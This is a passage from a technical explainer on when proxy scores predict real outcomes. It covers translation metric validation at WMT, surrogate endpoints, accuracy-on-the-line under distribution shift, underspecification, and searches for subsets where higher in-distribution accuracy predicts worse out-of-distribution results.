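The remedy is to measure a random sample of the rejected models. Suppose the firm tried its top 5 of 20 models and found 4 good enough to use. It now tries 3 of the 15 it rejected, at £3,000 each, and finds 1 good enough. Each of the 3 represents 5 rejected models, so the firm should count it five times in any average or correlation. The firm would then estimate that 5 of the rejected models were good enough, and that the screen passed 4 of the 9 good models.

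With only three trials, the true number of good models among the 15 could be anything from 1 to 13, so the trials can reveal that a screen is badly wrong but can't measure how good it is.

### Nearly twenty years of translation metrics

Machine translation researchers have run validation studies since well before large language models. Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held an annual comparison of automatic metrics with human judgement. A metric is a program that scores translations, usually by comparing them with a human translator's version. BLEU, the best-known metric, counts the word sequences that appear in both. In these studies, the translation systems are the candidates, the metric gives the proxy score, and human ratings are the target.

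In 2019, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings over 22 systems that translated English into German. When Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn left out two systems that were far worse than the rest (*Tangled up in BLEU*, 2020), the correlation fell to 0.81. For YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the original text, it fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Like test A in the invented table, YiSi-2 could detect a terrible system but didn't help to rank the others. A single system can also lower the correlation. Among the systems that translated English into Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and its correlation with human ratings was −0.77. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13.

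Mathur and colleagues decide which systems to leave out by taking each system's distance from the median human score and dividing it by 1.483 times the median of all those distances. They drop any system whose result is above 2.5. In the invented table, this removes only model 6, at 7.9. The rule uses only human ratings. A system that the metric badly misjudges is evidence against the metric, so the analyst shouldn't drop it for not fitting the pattern. For the same reason, it is best to report the correlation both with and without the outliers.

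A correlation measured on only four systems is too unreliable to show whether a metric fails on good translations. The organisers of the 2019 comparison had also noticed that, for some language pairs, correlations shrank or turned negative among the best four systems, which seemed to show such a failure. But when Mathur and colleagues slid a window of four systems up the German–English ranking, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments on systems 2 to 5 and had a correlation of −1 on systems 1 to 4. No metric gets that much worse in one step. By Fisher's formula, the standard error of z is 1 when n = 4, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with anything from −0.96 to 0.96.

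WMT has changed the statistic it uses to evaluate metrics several times. It began with Spearman correlation, which penalised metrics for reversing systems that were almost equal, and switched to Pearson in 2014. From 2021 to 2023 it used pairwise accuracy. It now uses a soft version that also accounts for how certain each difference between two systems is. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the soft version and the original, hard version gave nearly the same results in the 2025 comparison. However, the soft version separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, while the hard version separated them into 10.

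That year's texts were deliberately difficult, and many of the language pairs were new. The figures below are pairwise accuracies for ranking whole systems, averaged over 14 language pairs.

| Metric | How it works | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | A general language model, asked for a score | 84.9% |
| chrF | Counts matching sequences of characters | 78.3% |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human ratings from earlier years | 70.1% |
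| Sentinel-cand | Reads only the translation, so can't check its meaning | 57.3% |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Trained on earlier ratings, and uses no human translation | 51.5% |

COMETKiwi-22 was one of the best metrics of its kind in 2022. Three years later it did little better than chance, and worse than a deliberately handicapped metric included as a control. Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including harder texts, longer passages and more varied languages, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

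A metric that ranks systems well may still be poor at judging single translations. In 2025, chrF and two other simple metrics that need a human translation for comparison did best on single passages, while general language models did badly. Anyone using a metric to decide which letters a person should check needs to validate it separately for that purpose.

Language models seem to have improved at this since. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison for eight translation directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash was ahead of chrF and COMET-22 at scoring both systems and single passages. For systems, its soft pairwise accuracy was 0.924, compared with 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET-22. The older metrics look much better here than in 2025, but the language pairs are different, so the gap doesn't measure a year's progress.

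Results can be much worse on less usual kinds of text. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) tested XCOMET, another trained metric, on social media posts. In 29.36% of the samples, XCOMET gave a high score to a translation that people rated as poor. It even tended to score severe errors above milder ones. The paper attributes this to slang and cultural references being translated word for word. This causes the worst errors but keeps the translation close to the original in a way that such metrics score highly.

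*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested several metrics on translations of two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. For one work, nearly all the translations were good, and no metric correlated significantly with expert ratings. For the other, quality varied widely, and the best metric had a correlation of 0.85. The narrow range of quality in the first set (range restriction) could produce that contrast even if the metric were equally good on both texts.

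WMT also has a mild selective labels problem. In 2025 the organisers used automatic metrics to help choose which systems people would rate, so a good system that the metrics scored badly was less likely to get the human rating that would have exposed the mistake.

### When raising the score raises the target

So far we have considered only models that already exist. A developer wants to know whether a change that raises a model's score will also raise its target result. A high correlation across models doesn't show that it will.

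In medicine, improving a measurement that predicts an outcome can make the outcome worse. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that doctors use in place of the outcome patients care about. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, made death more likely, with 63 deaths among the 755 patients taking them and 26 among the 743 on placebo.

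Translation metrics show a milder version of the same problem. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the WMT organisers warn that some systems had been tuned to the metrics used in the automatic ranking, and that a human ranking would replace the automatic one. Lavie and colleagues examined the effect by recalculating the metrics' agreement with human judgments on a subset of the systems. COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while chrF's barely changed.

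To test a score as a surrogate for the target, a developer has to study changes to models instead of finished models. The developer measures the score and the target before and after each of several changes, such as adding training data or using a new prompt, and checks whether the changes that raised the score most also raised the target most. Suppose the target is the share of drafts sent unchanged. Doubling a model's size raises its benchmark score by 10 points and that share by 6 points, while training it on practice questions in the benchmark's format raises the score by 10 points without affecting the share. The score is then a good surrogate for judging the increase in size but useless for judging the practice training. A study of finished models would miss this if none of them had been trained on practice questions.

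Companies that run websites do the same with their experiments, in which random groups of users see different versions of a page. They want to know whether a change that brings more clicks this week will bring more visits next year, so they compare the two effects across many past experiments. But if one group happens to contain keener users, it will click more and also come back more, even if the change did nothing. The two effects will then correlate by chance if they are measured on the same people. Measuring clicks on one half of the users and later visits on the other half removes this problem.

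## Predicting accuracy after a shift from accuracy before it

A validation study needs results under the new conditions for a fair number of models, and such results are scarce. In image classification, researchers can often predict them instead. On many pairs of datasets, a model's accuracy on the old data almost determines its accuracy on the new data, even when the two accuracies differ by more than ten points.

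### The rebuilt test sets

The idea came from a check for overfitting. By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years testing models on the same images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes) and keeping whatever raised the score. If they had only been fitting quirks of those images, newer models would have little advantage on different ones. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions.

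Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order hardly changed. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place, while the top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third. In percentage points, the results lay close to two straight lines:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
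- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. If overfitting had grown over the years, the gain on the new images would have been less than a point. Overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same few points.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set from one pool of correctly labelled images, choosing images by how often labellers had picked them as examples of their class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for the version that best matched the original's picking rates, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most-picked images. The choice of images thus changed average accuracy by about 14 points, but on all three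 versions the models still lay close to a line when their new accuracy was plotted against their original accuracy.

### The probit scale

A straight line in raw accuracy can't hold everywhere. By the CIFAR-10 formula, a classifier with 43% on the old images would get 0% on the new ones, and guessing gets 10%. Recht and colleagues found a better fit after a *probit transform*, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a single point can be half of the remaining errors. With Φ for the area to the left of a point and Φ⁻¹ for the transform, the line is

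Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept.

Here is an invented fit with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.4.

| ID accuracy | Probit | 0.9 × probit − 0.4 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.69 | 95% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.08 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.17 | 43% |

The five points between the second and third models become almost nine after the shift.

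### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to see whether the pattern held beyond rebuilt test sets. They plotted each model's in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) results on probit axes. R² is the share of the variation in the transformed OOD results that the fitted line accounts for. *Pretrained* models were first trained on another dataset, here ImageNet.

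| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

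The wildlife results are macro F1 scores, which penalise both missed animals and false alarms and give each species equal weight.

Neural networks fell on the same lines as far older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training pictures. Training for longer or on more of the same data moved a model along the same line.

The two wildlife fits correspond to correlations of about 0.94 for the pretrained models and 0.73 for the others. By the gain formula, picking the top scorer of 20 would give an expected regret of 0.11 standard deviations among the pretrained models and 0.50 among the others. If scores follow a bell curve, range restriction would lower the correlations within the top tenth to about 0.75 and 0.40. These figures make the wildlife screen's 9.8-point loss, described in the first section, less surprising.

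Some shifts have no such line at all, and tissue slides from a new hospital are the best-known case.

### What a line supports

The chooser can rank models knowing only that the line exists and rises, but predicting their accuracy after the shift also requires its slope and intercept. To estimate those, somebody has to label data from the new setting and test several models on it. After that, ID accuracy is enough to predict how accurate another model of the same kind will be in that setting. On the invented line, a buyer who needs 80% after the shift would need a model that scores about 92% on the ID test. For shifts with very tight lines, Miller and colleagues conjecture that such predictions are right to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on the ID data alone.

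They also think that after finding a line for one shift, it is reasonable to expect lines for similar shifts. The slope and intercept may differ, though, as they did across the three versions of the rebuilt ImageNet set. A hospital that has calibrated its pass mark at one site would therefore have to recalibrate it at the next.

A line fitted to one kind of model may also be wrong for another kind. Miller and colleagues describe an easy way to build an exception. If the invented model with 95% ID and 86% OOD accuracy on a ten-class problem guesses at random on half the images, its accuracy falls to 52.5% ID and 48% OOD. The line would give 37% OOD for a model with 52.5% ID, so the altered model is 11 points above the line, although it is less accurate than the original both ID and OOD. Researchers call the height above the line *effective robustness*, and it means little without the accuracy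 itself.

### Why a line can arise

Recht and colleagues offered a simple account in which each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill. If the difficulties are normally distributed and the chance of a right answer rises with skill along a cumulative normal curve, the models' probit-transformed accuracies on two test sets lie on a line. But this account assumes that a single number describes each model, which already guarantees that the models rank the same on both test sets.

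Miller and colleagues start from the data instead:

1. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list x of d numbers, equal to y × μ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in every number. The list μ is the centre of class +1.
2. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum θ·x.
3. For an example of class +1, θ·x is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation |θ|σ, where |θ| is the length of θ. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / |θ|σ). The probit of the accuracy is therefore the ratio of signal to noise.
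4. The shift moves the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the noise to γσ.
5. Repeating the third step with the new values gives

   new probit = (α/γ) × old probit + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / |θ|).

6. The training data held no information about Δ, so θ and Δ are unrelated directions. When d is large, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, and θ·Δ / |θ| is typically only about 1/√d. The last term nearly vanishes, leaving a line with slope α/γ.

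The slope depends on the shift, not the classifier, so very different classifiers can share a line. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues used 100,000 numbers per example, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.03. The last term is then typically about 0.05, so a classifier with 90% accuracy before the shift gets about 82% after it, within a little over one percentage point. With 100 numbers per example and the other values unchanged, the term would be about 1.6, which is too large for the line to predict accuracy well.

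This model is far simpler than real photographs, and its line always maps 50% accuracy before the shift to 50% after it, so it doesn't explain the intercepts in real fits. But one of its predictions did match a test. If the original noise is larger in some directions than others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, classifiers that rely on the less noisy directions lose the most accuracy, and there should be no single line. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the added noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

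### Why general bounds do not predict it

Older theory limits how far apart the two accuracies can be:

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions.

ImageNet models lost up to 14 points on the rebuilt set, so the distance there must be at least 0.14. At a distance of 0.14, a model with 83% accuracy could end up anywhere from 69% to 97%, and one with 77% could end up anywhere from 63% to 91%, so either could score higher. The bound is this loose because it covers every possible classifier, including one that fails on exactly the images the shift makes more common. The sixth step above assumes that ordinary training doesn't single out those images. The bound gives a precise prediction only when accuracy is nearly the same before and after the shift, but the ImageNet results were predictable even though accuracy fell by more than ten points.

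### Pretraining and separate lines

The sixth step can fail for a pretrained model, because its earlier training data may have included something like the new conditions. Miller and colleagues *fine-tuned* models pretrained on ImageNet, which means they trained them further on the task's own data. These models did better on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, they fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet helps with new camera positions because it shows objects from many viewpoints, but that this doesn't help with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

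The clearest separate line belongs to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images and their captions. CLIP can classify images *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the task's labelled images, by picking the class description that best fits each one. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot classification shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images by up to 75%.

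Fine-tuned models show how the choice of line affects a screen. The table gives accuracies for a larger CLIP model from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) and a smaller one from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). The "2019 line" column is calculated with Recht and colleagues' ImageNet formula. Renditions are depictions such as paintings and toys.

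| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 2019 line | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, zero-shot | 75.6 | 69.9 | 63.7 | 87.9 | 59.6 |
| Larger, fine-tuned | 84.7 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 54.4 |
| Smaller, zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 77.6 | 48.3 |
| Smaller, fine-tuned | 81.3 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 45.1 |

On ImageNet-V2, the zero-shot models are about six points above the 2019 line, and fine-tuning brings them almost back to it. Ranking the four models by ImageNet accuracy gives the right order for ImageNet-V2, but on renditions the top-ranked model is 12.5 points worse than the best. Other ways of fine-tuning lose less accuracy. One of them, FLYP, took the larger model to 86.2% on ImageNet and left it at 83.8% on renditions.

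The variety of the pretraining data seems to matter more than the amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of the training set doesn't change effective robustness. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), models trained on any of six large collections were robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on different kinds of image. The one trained only on natural images was much closer to ordinary ImageNet models on renditions and sketches. So CLIP's advantage on renditions and sketches probably comes partly from the drawings in its training data.

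*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models using several in-distribution test sets instead of ImageNet alone, because ImageNet is in-distribution for models trained on it but not for CLIP. By that standard, zero-shot CLIP has no effective robustness gain. This is a good objection to calling CLIP robust, but a buyer who has only ImageNet scores still needs a separate line to predict CLIP's accuracy after a shift.

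Architecture may matter too. *CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's usual image network with a design called Mamba and claims that architecture can matter more than the scale of the data. Its best version beat the best conventional one by an average of 2.0 points over five shifted test sets, though the conventional design won on two of them. A model can also gain raw accuracy by moving up the same line relating accuracy before and after the shift, so this gain alone doesn't show that Mamba models follow a separate line.

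### Newer and multimodal models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare accuracies without refitting the lines, and they support the pattern better within one kind of model than across kinds. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually stronger disturbances, found that ID and OOD accuracy correlate. Larger models lost less accuracy, but in the family it examined, their higher ID accuracy explained the advantage. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still treats accuracy on clean images as a strong baseline for predicting accuracy on disturbed ones. The benefit of adding summaries of how each model responded to artificial disturbances depended on the target and the baseline.

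Which kind of model is most robust depends on the shift. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model pretrained on images without labels. Of the models compared, it was the most robust on artificially corrupted images, but it did slightly worse than PE, a model trained on images with text, on two sets of difficult photographs. Chatbots that accept images may need a separate trend line relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that their patterns of right and wrong answers on ImageNet resemble one another and correlate only weakly with those of other models.

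The pattern also holds for text. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that question-answering models' scores on passages from sources other than Wikipedia fell close to a line when plotted against their scores on Wikipedia passages. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions of six benchmarks and tested 34 language models on them. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed fairly stable. Much of that stability may come from pairs of models so far apart that almost any test would rank them correctly, since the models' average accuracy on the benchmarks ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%.

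*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest language-model counterpart to the image experiments. It measured *loss*, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability, in more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. Loss on general text predicted loss on benchmark answers along a smooth curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, but changing the architecture or the model's size barely moved it, which matches the findings for CLIP. However, a buyer can't infer accuracy from such a curve. One family of models followed it closely on a set of science questions but never did better than chance.

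## Recognising when a better score predicts worse results

When models' accuracy after a shift rises linearly with their accuracy before it, the old score is a good guide to which model will do better, even if every model loses accuracy. Under some shifts this relationship doesn't hold, and models that tie on the old test can end up tens of points apart. In some groups of models, those with better old scores do worse after the shift. Detecting either problem requires more than the old scores.

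### Ties that hide differences

Camelyon17 is a collection of breast cancer tissue slides from several hospitals. The task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains any tumour. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so images from a new hospital differ from those a model was trained on. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a hospital they had not seen. Guessing gives 50%, so someone who picked one of these models at random could have ended up with a useless one.

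The spread remained wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed it a good deal but didn't remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Part of the spread may come from the test, because patches from one slide look alike and thousands of them may amount to far fewer independent examples. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 images, using fewer distinct test images increased the scatter much more than using fewer distinct training images.

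D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

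In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained model, changing only the seed and how the new weights were initialised. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

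| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, contrast strongly altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, brightness strongly altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The best of the 50 ResNets on pixelated images should be about 2.25 × 2.4 = 5.4 points above their average, according to the gain formula. ImageNet accuracy doesn't help identify that model, because the intervals for the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each kind of altered image all included zero. The ResNets differed on ordinary images by about as much as chance would produce, so their ImageNet ranking contained almost no information. ImageNet accuracy still correctly separates BiT from the ResNets, since BiT is ahead in every row.

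D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical models. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed only in their starting weights for fine-tuning. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence from ten skin-condition classifiers was weaker. Accuracy within some skin types seemed to vary a lot between versions, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise for only one of the four types checked, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

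### How a misleading cue turns the slope negative

Underspecification makes the score uninformative, but it becomes misleading when models score higher by using a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps in the training data and fails elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought were cancerous, so the marks predicted the diagnosis well. A clinic that uses the classifier to make the diagnosis won't have those marks.

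In a hypothetical version, classifying lesions by the ink is right 90% of the time at the old hospital and 50% of the time at a new clinic, where people mark lesions for many different reasons. Each model classifies some share of its cases by the ink and the rest by the lesion itself. Each model's accuracy when it uses the lesion is the same at both places.

| Model | Accuracy when judging the lesion | Share of cases decided by ink | Old hospital | New clinic |
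|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 30% | 83% | 71% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 86% | 62% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 76% | 64% |
| 5 | 60% | 30% | 69% | 57% |

Model 2, for example, gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83 at the old hospital and 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 at the clinic. Models 1 to 3 are equally good at judging lesions and differ only in their use of ink. Among them, each point gained at the old hospital means three points lost at the clinic, and picking the top scorer at the old hospital leads to a regret of 18 points. Models 2, 4 and 5 use ink equally and differ only in skill, so those that score higher at the old hospital also score higher at the clinic.

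So the same shift can produce a rising or a falling line, depending on how the candidates differ. For the line to fall, the cue only has to be more accurate than the model's judgement of the lesion itself at the old site and less accurate at the new one; it needn't reverse its meaning. If a model judged lesions with 95% accuracy, relying on the ink would lower its score at both sites.

### Inverse patterns in real data

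By 2022, large studies had found that models with better scores on familiar data also tended to score better under changed conditions on many datasets, with no clear pattern on others. In one of these studies, Wenzel and colleagues reported observing no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that such studies had chosen their models in a way that hid the trade-offs.

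They took ten neural networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For almost every network, ID accuracy rose slightly with more passes while accuracy at the unseen hospital fell. They also trained 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. These covered a much wider range of accuracies and made the fall obvious. In some plots, accuracy at the unseen hospital first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

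Then they kept only the standard models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical strip of models with nearly equal ID accuracy and very different accuracy at the new hospital, as Wenzel and colleagues had seen. If a study keeps only the models with the best ID accuracy, it excludes the ones that would have shown the trade-off, so its results can't show that selecting by ID accuracy is safe.

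Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets with ordinary training methods. This matters because a special method had made those 24,000 models diverse on purpose, and nobody would deploy most of them. On two of the other datasets, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at clearly different stages of training. Developers often use ID accuracy to decide when to stop training, so they could miss the stage with the best OOD accuracy. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Other methods had beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their Camelyon17 experiment by building in more knowledge of the task.

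In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data can also make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images, using a version of the data in which the region of the world helped to predict the label. When half the training labels were subject to random errors and the models fitted every one of them, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely related. The relation was positive without the errors, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the models did not fit them all.

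To see why, suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The relevant features can't account for a wrong label, so a model that memorises wrong labels has to put weight on irrelevant ones, which Sanyal and colleagues call *nuisance features*. Say it puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 100 nuisance features, and its total for a correct "yes" is 2. If a shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the answer changes to "no". With only 20 nuisance features, the total would fall by 0.5 and the answer would still be "yes".

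In their simulation, only one of 300 features mattered and 20% of labels were wrong. More training data always raised in-distribution accuracy, but it lowered out-of-distribution accuracy because it gave the model more wrong labels to memorise. Collecting more data of the same quality can therefore improve a model's score while making it perform worse when conditions change.

An inverse relation needs a particular kind of shift. In the simulation, the relation was inverse when the shift pointed within 45 degrees of directly against the model's weights. It turned positive as the angle approached 90 degrees, which is the usual angle for an unrelated shift, as in the last section's derivation of the straight line. Half the labels were also noisy, which is a lot. The experiments are best read as showing that memorised errors can reverse the line, but not how often they do.

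In the satellite result, a spurious correlation without label noise was not enough to turn the slope negative. This may seem to conflict with Teney and colleagues, but the ink example suggests how both can be right. If the models differ mostly in skill, the slope is positive even when all of them use the misleading cue.

Both papers showed that reversals happen, but neither measured how common they are, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. Naganuma and colleagues later varied the training settings more widely than earlier studies had and, according to Teney and colleagues, found a broader range of patterns than the straight line. The next question was whether a dataset with a clear rising line could still contain a reversal within it.

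### Searching for images that reverse the line

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, OODSelect, to look for cases where a better score predicts worse results.

1. Train many models on the ID data, up to 4,200 for one dataset, and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD image, with a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong.
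3. Choose how many images the subset should contain. Call this number S.
4. Look for the S images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy, after a probit transform of both.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The method instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)².

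The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size, and λ sets how heavily. The weights end up close to either 0, which leaves an image out, or 1, which keeps it.

A search like this could find subsets whose correlation arises only by chance in one group of models. To guard against that, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to find the subsets, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.

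The largest reversal was in chest X-rays, which the models had to classify as normal or abnormal. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, from a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The paper's full results, which the next table uses, give 0.85 and a weaker −0.46 for the same sizes, but −0.83 for 50,000 X-rays.

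| OOD test | Correlation, all examples | Rank correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 0.90 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour patches, one unseen hospital | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
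| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Sketches (from a dataset called PACS) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 250 of 3,929 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive their results, because the rank correlations are similar. They are similar for the X-rays and the comments, but the reversal in rank is slight for the wildlife cameras, and there is none for the tumour patches and sketches at these sizes. For the patches and sketches, a minority of unusual models probably produces the negative correlation, and ranking models by their ID scores would still do better than chance on the subset.

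Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with random subsets and with subsets of the images that models most often got wrong. The random subsets kept the positive correlation, although it was weak in some very small ones. The subsets of often-missed images mostly had correlations near zero, which Salaudeen and colleagues take as evidence that OODSelect finds something other than difficult images. The 2,500 tumour patches that models missed most often were an exception, with a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with 0.26 for OODSelect's subset of the same size.

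The reversal also depends on the models. On X-rays, it weakened but didn't disappear when the models used to find the subset had a different type of architecture from those used to test it. Models trained on images and text, but not on the task itself, had positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 for one set of photographs to 1.00 for tumour patches. These models may never have learned the misleading cues, or they may have seen the test images during training.

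### What a searched-for subset can show

Leaving images out can easily reverse a comparison. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 images. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 150, only model A is right on 170, and only model B is right on 80. A wins by 77% to 68%. If we remove 100 of the images that only A got right, B wins on the remaining 900 by 75.6% to 74.4%. Although this reversal holds on nine tenths of the data, it shows only that B was sometimes right when A was wrong.

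OODSelect's results are more convincing because they were tested on separate models. If the better models had got the selected images wrong by chance, a subset found with one group of models wouldn't show a reversal in another. So models with higher ID accuracy really do tend to do worse on some images. But the method has no similar check with new images, because it measures the reversal on the same images it selected using models' answers.

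A reversal also doesn't prove that a spurious correlation caused it. A mislabelled image has the same effect, because a good model is marked wrong for giving the true answer, while a poor model may be marked right by mistake. Comparing with the most-missed images doesn't rule this out, because weak models miss those images too. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the explanation for most of 55,000 X-rays, but a subset's accuracy is an average, so a minority of images with strong reversals can make the correlation negative.

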